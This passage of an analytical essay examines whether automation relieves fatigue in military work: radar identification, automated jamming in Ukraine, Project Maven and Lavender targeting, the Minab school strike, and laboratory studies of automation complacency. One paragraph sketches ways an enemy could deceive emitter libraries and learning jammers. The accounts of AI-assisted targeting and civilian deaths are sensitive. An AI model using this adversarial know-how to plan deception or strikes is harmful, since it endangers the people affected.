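Researchers are trying to make such tests harder. *RadarML* (2026) provides a set of radar signals transmitted over the air, with 1,000 pulses per variant, and includes some unusual waveforms that are harder to recognise than traditional ones. But military test ranges cannot reproduce the density of signals in a major war, which DOT&E calls a limit on all its electronic warfare assessments. DOT&E judged the F-15 fighter's new electronic warfare suite effective where it was tested, but called the suite's full capability "unknown in modern combat environments", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* reports.

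### Wrong labels

Different radars can produce very similar measurements. The invented library below has three entries, with frequency in gigahertz and pulse length in microseconds.

| Emitter | Frequency | Pulse length | Pulses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant ship's navigation radar | 9.38–9.44 | 0.05–1.0 | 500–3,000 |
| Friendly patrol boat's radar | 9.30–9.50 | 0.1–0.8 | 800–2,000 |
| Hostile missile boat's radar | 9.35–9.45 | 0.3–0.9 | 1,000–1,800 |

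A signal at 9.41 gigahertz, with pulses of 0.5 microseconds repeated 1,200 times a second, fits all three. More careful measurement may separate them, but not if both sides have the same radar, as Russia and Ukraine did after inheriting Soviet equipment. The crew then needs other information, such as where its own boats are. No receiver can identify an aircraft whose radar is switched off. Dyess quotes a 1988 account that airliners over the Persian Gulf often flew with their radar off, as military aircraft did.

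Learning systems add a source of error because an ordinary classifier has to choose among the types in its training data. It therefore labels a new signal as the nearest known type, a mistake that the SLQ-32's "unknown" symbol was meant to avoid. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) makes this point about unauthorised wireless devices, which such a classifier would accept as legitimate.

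The classifier's stated confidence may not reveal the mistake. Many classifiers give each known type a score, s, and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ)*

Suppose three types of radar score 4, 1 and 0. The first gets a probability of about 94 percent. Now suppose the signal resembles none of them, and the three types score −6, −9 and −10. The first still gets about 94 percent, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A system that rejects every answer below 90 percent would still accept this one.

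Open-set recognition is the attempt to build classifiers that can label an input "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies it to drones' radio signals. One common method, OpenMax, measures how far a signal lies from typical examples of each known type and sets aside some probability for "none of these". *C²T-OpenMax* (2026), which works on Wi-Fi devices, warns that simpler confidence-based methods can remain overconfident about unknown signals. It is hard to set the limit beyond which a signal counts as unknown. A strict limit sends more signals back to the operator, who was already overloaded.

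An enemy who knows what is in the library can save an unfamiliar radar mode for wartime or imitate a merchant ship's radar. He can also scatter cheap transmitters that copy a missile's radar until crews waste their chaff or turn the alarm off. If a jammer learns from the enemy's reactions, radio operators could fall silent on purpose to teach it that a useless technique works. Any trick that works against one ship's library will work against every ship with the same library.

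### Jamming one's own side

Jamming can cut off friendly radios and drones that use the same frequencies as the enemy's. Soldiers call this electronic fratricide. A unit that loses its radio link can miss a warning, and a drone pilot can lose an interceptor just before it reaches its target.

Software can check a list of friendly channels every time, as it can with flight plans in air defence, if someone keeps the list up to date. The US Army has a system that shows units their own emissions, and the colonel in charge of the project told Soldier Systems (2026) that it "prevents electronic fratricide". A unit must know what it is transmitting to prevent this, but that would not be enough if a neighbouring unit changed frequency without telling anyone.

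### Ukraine's networks

When the full-scale war began in 2022, Ukrainian electronic warfare consisted of separate groups along the front, whose operators found and jammed targets themselves. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Electronic Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes newer systems that combine detection, identification and jamming. They can also intercept a drone's video feed to check what they have found.

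The largest project, Atlas by the Ukrainian company Kvertus, links detectors called Azimuth with jammers called Mirage. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), a Mirage can run for up to 20 hours and starts jamming without a soldier switching it on. Armada International's *No Pasarán* says a single operator controls the connected equipment. The Defense Post's *Ukraine Unveils New System That Links 'Thousands' of EW Units Against Drones* says Atlas makes "some decisions on its own", but not which ones.

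Much of Atlas is still a plan. Reports put its intended length at between 1,200 and 1,500 kilometres, and dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, put the cost at about 5.2 billion hryvnias. Kvertus said that several brigades were already using Atlas (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Kvertus develops defence system for 'neutralising' UAVs at 1,800 m*).

A jammer that starts automatically removes one chance of error for an exhausted soldier in a trench, because he no longer has to notice the drone in time. Kvertus's chief executive, Yaroslav Filimonov, goes further in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, arguing that infantry should ideally not have to think about drones at all, because an operator further back would watch the sky for them. That operator would presumably be safer and better rested, but if the automatic jamming failed, a lapse at that one screen could leave several positions without warning.

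The developers of Ai-Petri, another Ukrainian system, justify automation on the grounds that a person cannot coordinate many separate weapons and jammers quickly enough in a mass attack. Their software assigns targets to each and chooses jamming channels to avoid cutting off Ukraine's own interceptors, though they have not said how often it still jams one. The system was running experimentally in Kyiv, Odesa and Zaporizhzhia in the autumn of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Developers of Ai-Petri electronic warfare system move away from hardware*.

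Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare department of Ukraine's Ground Forces, said jamming neutralises over half of Russian aerial targets, according to Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*. His figure does not separate automatic jammers from those that people switch on.

Many drones now use no signal that a jammer could block. Some trail a fibre-optic cable and send no radio signal. Filimonov said these had not replaced radio-controlled drones in 2025, because cable is heavy, costly and apt to snag. However, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that two zones of jamming over Kyiv block Shaheds that rely on satellite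 navigation or radio control, but autonomous ones still get through. An automatic receiver will miss a drone that sends no radio signal at any hour of the day, and detecting it requires a different sensor, such as radar or a camera.

None of these accounts includes measurements of operators' workload or errors. Most of the figures come from manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, and they describe coverage, range or drones stopped. Like the air force's nightly totals, they cannot show how much of any improvement came from relieving tired operators.

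## Automating intelligence work

Air defence crews and jammer operators often have only seconds to react. Intelligence analysts usually have longer, but they have far more material to search. They screen hours of video or thousands of images to find an object, then judge what it is and whether a commander may attack it. Fatigue is a better reason to automate the screening than the judgement, just as in air defence it is a better reason to automate detection than firing.

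In February 2010 an American air strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed three vehicles for more than three hours and taken the passengers for Taliban fighters. Video analysts in Florida, watching the same pictures, reported seeing children, but the crew disputed this and the officer who ordered the strike never received a clear warning. The Army's inquiry blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting. Because the analysts had already spotted the children, software that did the same would have helped only if its alert had reached that officer directly.

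### Hours of video

General James Cartwright, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in 2010 that an analyst "stares at Death TV for hours on end" waiting for something to move. In January that year, the New York Times had reported that American drones recorded about 24 years of video over Afghanistan and Iraq in 2009. One person working eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 120 years to watch it. A year later the newspaper put the Air Force's load at about 1,000 hours of video a day. Many analysts worked 12-hour shifts, although most of the decline in vigilance occurs within the first half hour.

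The crews who fly the drones are tired too. Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed Predator crews in 2008, after the Air Force had changed their shifts to reduce fatigue, and found no significant improvement. About 40 percent thought they had a moderate to high chance of falling asleep while operating an armed aircraft. In a larger Air Force survey, which NPR reported in 2011, 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots had high stress. The main causes were long hours and frequent shift changes due to a shortage of staff.

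Neither survey counted what the crews missed or measured how much of a shift passed with nothing to report. When a crew watches one house from the air for days to learn who lives there, nearly the whole shift may pass that way.

In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video automatically. His memo said it would help reduce the "human factors burden" of analysing the video, so easing the strain on analysts was one of the official reasons for the project from the start.

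### How Maven finds a vehicle

Engineers build a detection model of this kind in five steps.

1. People draw boxes around objects in many images and label each box, for instance "truck" or "launcher".
2. The model produces its own boxes and labels for the same images.
3. A program measures how far these differ from the human ones, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference.
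4. After many repetitions, engineers test the model on labelled images that they kept out of the training.
5. They choose a score above which the system shows a detection to an analyst. A lower score means fewer misses and more false alarms.

Maven's staff had labelled 150,000 images by December 2017, and the collection later grew to at least 4 million, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Labelling is itself dull work, and if a tired labeller overlooks a tank, training treats that tank as background. The model may then repeat the mistake whenever it is used.

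Objects in satellite images are also very small. An official interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* compared finding them with face recognition at an airport, where the face fills about 80 percent of the picture and nobody is hiding it. In a satellite image of an area 10 kilometres square, with pixels half a metre across, a launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide would take up 144 of 400 million pixels, or about one in 2.8 million. A person would have to enlarge and search the image piece by piece, and could easily lose concentration before reaching the launcher.

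Two related systems share the name Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs NGA Maven, which finds objects in images. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines those detections with other intelligence. It is also used to manage targets and plan operations, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* On its map, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. An analyst can therefore move from a detection to a proposed strike without leaving the system, which makes it easy to treat a screening result as a judgement already made.

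### Accuracy against human analysts

A week into Maven's first combat trials, the model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Bloomberg published less favourable figures in 2024: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, an article about Maven in Ukraine, repeats these figures. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* attributes the 84 percent to analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It also reports that desert scenes were over-represented in the training data, which may explain the poor results in snow.

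These figures describe the system as of early 2024, though Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) still quoted the 60 percent as current. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing his industry's drones, which have to recognise targets in flight, so his estimate does not measure Maven's performance.

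NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page, makes a much stronger claim, listing among the agency's successes improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, an American group that campaigns for faster adoption of AI, calls the technology mature and criticises US intelligence organisations for still relying mainly on people to examine images. NGA also invites companies to have their models validated in a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). None of this is a published comparison with analysts, and no newer one appears to be available. The models have probably improved since 2024, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

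If both of the 2024 percentages were shares of real tanks found, the software found 60 percent and the analysts 84 percent. Analysts who looked only at what the software flagged, and recognised 84 percent of the tanks there, would find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent, of all the tanks. Without the software, they would find 84 percent of the tanks in the images they opened, so the software would increase the number found only if they would otherwise open fewer than 60 percent of the images. A force with more video than it can watch may well open fewer than that.

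Tiredness alone would be a poor reason to use such software, because an analyst's detection rate on the same images would have to fall from 84 to 60 percent to match the model's. Detection by Mackworth's volunteers fell by only about 10 percent after their first half hour, although an analyst who had missed a night's sleep might do much worse.

The published percentages also leave out false alarms. In screening, a model can save a great deal of tedious work even if most of its detections are wrong, provided that somebody checks them before anyone acts on them. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 images contain a launcher. A model that finds 18 of them and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the images without one flags about 118 images, about 100 of them wrongly. At 30 seconds per image, an analyst could check the flagged images in about an hour, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000.

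### Where the saved time goes

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told a conference in 2025 that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg had used the two Maven systems to match or exceed the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Breaking Defense, 2025). This comparison, the best-known claim about staffing, had already appeared in Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps adopted the software.

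The comparison measures efficiency, not how many targets were correct. Its count of 20 people covers only the cell and leaves out those elsewhere who label images, maintain the software and collect the intelligence. Still, a reduction in staff much smaller than a hundredfold would let a force run short shifts with frequent breaks.

Forces can also use the labour that automation saves to take on more work. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that, according to the study, the goal for the system and its soldiers was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the decisions equally and took no breaks, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

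NGA's analysts went through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the software's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. If their total working hours stayed the same, they spent on average about 29 percent less time on each image. That does no harm if the software discarded only empty images. The agency could instead have kept the volume constant and used the time saved to take a second look at doubtful detections or check a sample of the discarded images.

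Detection also creates a backlog. Whitworth said NGA was using AI to help sift through the millions of detections it receives every day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). Checking one million detections for ten seconds each would take about 350 eight-hour shifts. The agency therefore has to let software decide which detections people see, or accept that nobody will look at most of them.

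### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the most detailed account of hurried review. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred by hand and finding about 90 percent of them correct.

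Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held throughout, the list would have contained some 3,700 people who did not belong on it, and checking the target's sex would have removed very few of them.

The Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check the sample behind the 90 percent figure. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High-Tempo Military Operations*, gives an error rate of 10 to 20 percent, but the officers' account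 supports only the 10 percent.

Even a reliable error rate would depend on who counts as a militant. One source said that the people who trained the system had used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the data. A model trained on such labels could score well when tested against similar labels and still mark civilians for attack. The officers described pressure to produce more targets. A better-rested reviewer would not have caught many more mistakes in the same 20 seconds.

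### Warnings before 7 October 2023

People can misjudge what they have watched closely. On 29 August 2021, American drone crews followed an Afghan aid worker's car around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook him for a bomber, and killed him and nine other civilians. Mackiewicz lists this as a case of AI-assisted misidentification, but the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication among the people involved.

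The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 followed years of close surveillance. Cameras, radar and underground sensors covered the border with Gaza, and operators could remotely fire machine guns mounted on the fence. Young women soldiers watched the camera feeds in shifts. Survivors and former observers later told the BBC, Haaretz and other news organisations that in the months before the attack they had reported Hamas fighters rehearsing attacks and digging near the fence, and that their superiors had dismissed the reports.

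Other warnings met the same response. The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan of attack more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, concluded that commanders had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its abilities. They had assumed for years that Hamas did not want a large war.

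If the observers' accounts are correct, the screening worked, and a machine that never tired would have sent much the same reports to the same officers. Software might also have counted the rehearsals and shown that they were becoming more frequent, but commanders would still have had to accept that Hamas meant to do what it was rehearsing.

Reliance on equipment made the consequences worse. Senior Israeli security officials told The New York Times within days of the attack that the army had depended too heavily on remote surveillance. Hamas drones bombed the communication towers that served the cameras and guns, so observers lost their pictures and operators could not fire. The newspaper also reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. Automating the listening would not have helped, because the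 unit had chosen not to monitor those radios.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given higher totals. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found that it was.

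#### An old label

The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 it had its own wall and entrances, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area from 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the US database of possible targets, still labelled the building a military target, Just Security reports. Officers at US Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

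A US official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The analyst's note was in a software tool with no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As before 7 October, a person had made a correct observation that did not change the decision.

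In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's sources say that senior officers bypassed alerts about severely outdated intelligence and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were repeated prompts to verify the intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also recounts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions against harming civilians.

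#### What part the software played

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which drew partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates, according to The Washington Post. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

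Nobody has shown publicly that the software chose the school. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades. According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had given Maven outdated data. But Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images had all contributed to the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats that finding.

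These accounts are compatible, because the data could have been wrong before Maven processed it and officers could then have trusted the output too readily. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He also said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. A person who approves the result may not repeat the checks that used to be part of that work.

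The official findings might settle how much each cause mattered. In October 2026, however, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review of satellite images and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

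#### Whether a tireless machine would have helped

None of these accounts attributes the strike to tired analysts. One person familiar with the targeting process told The Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the staff. Three others said that older targets might not have received fresh vetting because the campaign was so fast and so large. Their statements are evidence that staff had too much work in too little time, which may also have exhausted them.

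Checking thousands of old targets for new walls and playgrounds is nevertheless the kind of dull work that people neglect. SCSP lists two proven uses of computer vision, one of which is change detection, which compares new images of a place with earlier ones. Such software could have flagged the Minab site in 2016 and every year afterwards. It would have needed a link to the target database, and an officer willing to remove the target or send someone to look again.

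Commanders might have bypassed an additional alert, as they had bypassed others. A stronger safeguard would stop the system from passing on any target whose intelligence is older than a set limit until an analyst has checked it. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or five hours for 100 analysts. The Israeli army has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. The rule would somewhat delay strikes on real military targets, mostly fixed buildings that had been on file for years.

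In its *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (July 2026), Senator Kaine's office asked the Pentagon what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern. Faster screening makes that procedure more important because it sends commanders more targets and leaves less time to hear objections to each one.

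## How people perform when a machine helps them or they supervise it

Software still leaves people with work in all three fields. An analyst checks the software's detections, a missile crew checks its labels, and a jammer operator watches in case the automatic mode fails. Very few experiments have tested how well tired people do these jobs. Two come close to testing whether automation protects against fatigue, one with students using a repair aid and the other with naval sonar operators.

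### Tired students with a repair aid

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology had 32 engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system ran itself until something broke, such as an oxygen valve. An alarm then came on, and the student had to work out the cause and order the right repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

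Half of the students had an aid that only named the fault. The other half had a more automated aid that also carried out the whole repair once they approved its diagnosis. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available only in the middle three.

Without the aid, students diagnosed 92 percent of faults correctly in the first block and 96 percent in the last. With it, they diagnosed over 98 percent correctly. Each block had six faults, so the aid prevented at most about one wrong diagnosis every two blocks. Accuracy was about the same at night as during the day, so tiredness had not reduced accuracy and the aid had no such loss to correct.

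Lack of sleep affected speed instead. Students with the fuller aid found faults as quickly at night as by day, while those with the simpler one were slower at first and then caught up. The fuller aid therefore gave better protection, but only for the main task. Responses to the icon slowed as the night went on, even while the aid was working. When the researchers took the aid away for the last block, students who had used the fuller version had much more trouble finding faults at night than by day, but those who had used the simpler one did not. A crew that relies on a machine all night may therefore perform worst if the machine stops working.

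The researchers also made the aid give one wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. The tired students checked more carefully, opening 97 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent by day, and spending about three seconds longer on checking. They may have sensed that they were impaired and tried to compensate, or checking may have helped them stay awake.

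This result is encouraging, but it rests on a difference of six people, each of whom faced one fault. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 percent of the time. The students were also only mildly impaired, with average reaction times of 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day. They had only one night to get through, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong. A crew several weeks into a deployment may not have the energy for extra checks. Most importantly, an alarm signalled every fault, so the experiment did not test whether tired people notice faults on their own.

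Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, tested 49 people on the same simulator, at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake beforehand. The early group again checked more, but their diagnoses were no better. Across both groups, repairs were correct 89 percent of the time when the aid was right, 66 percent when it was missing and 17 percent when it was wrong. The aid went missing only after it had been wrong, so people were probably on their guard by the time they had to work without it. They had also trained for well under an hour on this task, compared with more than four hours in Berlin, and some may have looked at the right readings without knowing what they meant.

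The same volunteers did a second set of tasks that included watching for a red warning light without an alarm. They noticed 85 percent of the lights in the afternoon and 64 percent in the early morning. The drop occurred only when another task, keeping a cursor on a target, was difficult. Most of the many things Clegg and colleagues measured did not change, so this result could be a fluke. It does fit the rest of the evidence, though, because diagnosis held up when people had an alarm, which is about the simplest form of automation, and noticing got worse when they did not.

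### Sonar operators awake for a day and a night

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested people much closer to the real job. They analysed results from 36 active-duty American service members formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Each did a realistic version of the task in four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours. In three sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The remaining session, at either 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day, had no cues.

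| Measure | Rested, no cues | Rested, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Fit between confidence and correctness (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | Not applicable | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Detection held steady through the night, but every operator had cues in both night sessions, so the experiment cannot show how many targets they would have found without them. The cues made no measurable difference to rested operators. Smith and colleagues attribute the steady detection to expertise and practice, because operators in one of their earlier experiments kept up their performance through a similar night without cues.

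The effect sizes, which express each difference in standard deviations, are uncertain. An effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The estimated effect of the cues on rested operators' detection was about zero, but the plausible range ran from about a third of a standard deviation in one direction to nearly as much in the other. Each session contained only five objects of the main type, or 180 across all 36 operators, so the difference between 80.5 and 78.3 percent is four objects.

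Practice may also have hidden some harm from fatigue, because operators did the sessions in order. They got faster each time and raised fewer false alarms at night than when rested.

Trust in the cues did fall, by 0.57 standard deviations between the rested session and the next morning (plausible range 0.20 to 0.94). The cues were as accurate as before, so the fall may be due to fatigue or to longer experience of their mistakes. The fit between operators' confidence and their correctness also fell, by 0.43 (0.10 to 0.77), because tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. Commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object, so a tired operator could find as many threats as before and still give worse advice.

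To find out whether an aid protects people against fatigue, researchers need results from people in all four combinations of rested or tired and aided or unaided:

*Protection = (tired with aid − tired without aid) − (rested with aid − rested without aid)*

Suppose rested operators find 80 percent of targets alone and 85 percent with cues, while tired ones find 70 percent alone and 84 percent with cues. The cues add 14 percentage points for tired operators and 5 for rested ones, so their protection against fatigue is the difference, 9 points. The Berlin psychologists tested all four combinations, although the unaided blocks always came first and last. They found no clear protection on accuracy. Smith and colleagues had no figure for tired operators working without the aid, so the protection can't be calculated for their study.

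### Why supervising a machine is another watch

In both experiments, people did a job with an aid. In many automatic systems, the machine does the job and the person only supervises. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problems with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants.

She argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over if it fails. But Mackworth had already shown how bad people are at watching for rare events. Designers can add an automatic alarm, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. And the person who takes over will be out of practice just when the job requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

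A more reliable machine is harder to supervise because it makes fewer errors to catch. If an automatic identification system makes one mistake every 1,000 hours, an operator who stands watch eight hours a day will have a chance to catch one about every four months. Ordinary radar operators at least see ships and aircraft come and go, so supervising a nearly perfect machine is duller than the job whose tedium led the force to buy it.

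In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how well people notice when an automatic system fails. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults, leaving the volunteers to catch those it missed. They caught 82 percent of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but 33 percent when its reliability stayed the same. This is the standard demonstration of complacency, which means monitoring a machine less often than its real failure rate warrants. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

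The volunteers were busy and took their attention away from whatever seemed to be working without their help, which is sensible up to a point. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who looks at a gauge exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures. To test for complacency, researchers have to record what people look at and compare it with what they should look at, as the Berlin psychologists did.

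People who have too little to do get distracted. Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013) had volunteers supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average they were distracted for almost half the time, and their attention declined as the session went on. Even four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The runner-up scored only 1 percent less than the winner by switching back to the screen at regular intervals. Forces could therefore give supervisors other work instead of ordering them to stare at a screen. But this depends on the system alerting them when it needs their input, and a system that has labelled an airliner as a missile will not do so because it has not detected its error.

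### What a higher degree of automation gains and costs

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects the people working with it. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation worked, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when it failed. These losses were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In air defence, this is the step from assessing what a track probably is to recommending that the crew fire at it.

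This suggests that automation should stop at analysis, but Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in full-scale simulators and did not find it. Experienced crews working with realistic displays may be able to keep track of what a machine is doing in ways that students in a laboratory cannot.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that even an aid that only analyses the problem can do harm. They tested 56 rested students on the Berlin simulator. One group worked alone, and the other three each had a different aid. The first aid named the fault, the second also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out the repair if the student approved. All three aids raised correct diagnoses to about 100 percent, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group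 over the same blocks.

Then each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students with the least automated aid followed it, as did seven of the 14 with the middle one and five of the 14 with the most automated. Of the 14 students working alone, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The wrong diagnoses misled many students, and the degree of automation made no clear difference.

The aid raised accuracy by 9 percentage points when it was right and cut it by 36 points, from 93 to 57 percent, when it was wrong. As a rough estimate from these figures, an aid has to be right more than 80 percent of the time to reduce errors overall.

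*Break-even reliability = loss when wrong ÷ (loss when wrong + gain when right) = 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 80 percent*

An aid that is right more than 80 percent of the time would reduce the total number of wrong diagnoses, assuming people treated it as these students did. Fatigue could lower this break-even point. If lack of sleep cut unaided accuracy by ten points on every fault but left aided accuracy unchanged, the gain when the aid is right would rise to 19 points and the loss when it is wrong would shrink to 26. The break-even point would then be 26 ÷ 45, or about 58 percent, so a mediocre aid that would hinder a rested crew could help an exhausted one. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious.

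Manzey and colleagues also recorded which readings the 18 misled students had opened. Seven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had, so the contradiction was on their screens, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error and appear to have looked without taking anything in. A rule that officers must open all the evidence before approving a strike would therefore stop only some mistakes of this kind. A computer log can show that an officer opened a satellite image, but not whether he noticed a playground in it.

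Experiencing failure seems to help more. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that seeing the aid fail changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. Earlier work with the simulator had found that people checked less if the aid had never failed during their training. The US Army's training for Patriot crews left out a known fault in how the system identified aircraft. Including known faults in exercises is inexpensive and would probably do more good than a general warning that no machine is perfect.

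### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's point about lost practice matters most when a machine fails or an enemy jams it. The Berlin students had trouble after only two hours of automation, which is too short to forget a skill, so they had more likely lost track of how the system was behaving. Losing a skill takes weeks or years and is harder to study.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Although the pilots had relied on automation for much of their careers, their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, if somewhat rusty. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a radar operator who has left identification to software for a year might remember which buttons to press but be slow to work out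 what an unlabelled aircraft is doing.

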